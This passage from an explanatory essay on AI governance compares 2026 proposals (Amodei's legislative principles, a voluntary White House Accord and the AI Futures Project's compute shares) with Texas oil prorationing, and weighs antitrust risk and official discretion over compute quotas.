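A compute limit with a Texas-style exemption could have similar effects. Suppose a government set the total at 600 units for the five invented developers and exempted D and E because they are small. D and E would grow as planned to 120 and 60 units. A, B and C would share the remaining 420 in proportion to their current compute, getting 175, 140 and 105. D would overtake C because of the rule, and C would have a reason to split into two smaller companies.

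### Three public routes for AI

None of the main proposals from 2026 would give each developer a quota of compute. The table compares them with the Texas system.

| Route | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed legislation | How soon a new model may help build the next one, and risky training | Congress | Outside evaluators check, and the government can block training |
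| White House Accord | Neither compute nor speed | Each company sets its own safety controls | Internal and outside auditors, and company boards |
| AI Futures Project's compute shares | How much compute may go to making models more capable | The US government | Third-party auditors, backed by government penalties |
| Texas Railroad Commission | Oil from each well, every month | An elected state commission | State officials and courts, with federal help across state lines |

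In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. A company could comply with the speed limits while buying as many chips as it liked. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His proposal would avoid the antitrust problem raised by his September plan for coordination between companies, because a statute would bind every company it covered.

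The White House Accord, which President Trump also signed, leaves enforcement to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies involved included the chip maker Nvidia and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

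The companies run little antitrust risk by signing the accord, because it doesn't limit what they sell. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect them if they agreed on a limit among themselves. After *Socony-Vacuum*, they couldn't count on the president's approval as a defense.

The AI Futures Project's compute shares come closest to a quota. The government would set minimum percentages of compute for outside customers and for published safety research, starting at perhaps 5% for safety and rising to 25%. The group thinks the government could start with almost no preparation, although some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. Interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the percentages if the penalties were harsh enough, but the group would prefer auditors.

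Every company would face the same percentages, so the government wouldn't have to decide how much compute each one deserved. That would avoid the fights over shares that OPEC has never settled and that Texas settled through politics. But the developers' total compute could keep growing, and the amount allowed for research would grow with it. A company limited to 5% for capabilities research could use three times as much compute for it after tripling its chips.

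The group suggests two other rules that could replace or follow the percentages. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, at least three times the wait Amodei proposes. Under the other, the government would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have outside experts assess each company. The group considers a risk limit the best option if the government runs it well. It also considers this option the easiest to abuse, because officials could pressure the assessors to punish a company they disliked, while equal percentages leave less room for favoritism.

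Individual compute quotas would give officials more discretion than equal percentage limits, because they would have to choose a number for each company. The US government has already intervened against a single developer, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models in June 2026. If officials also decided how many chips each company could use, they could put pressure on a developer without finding fault with any of its models.
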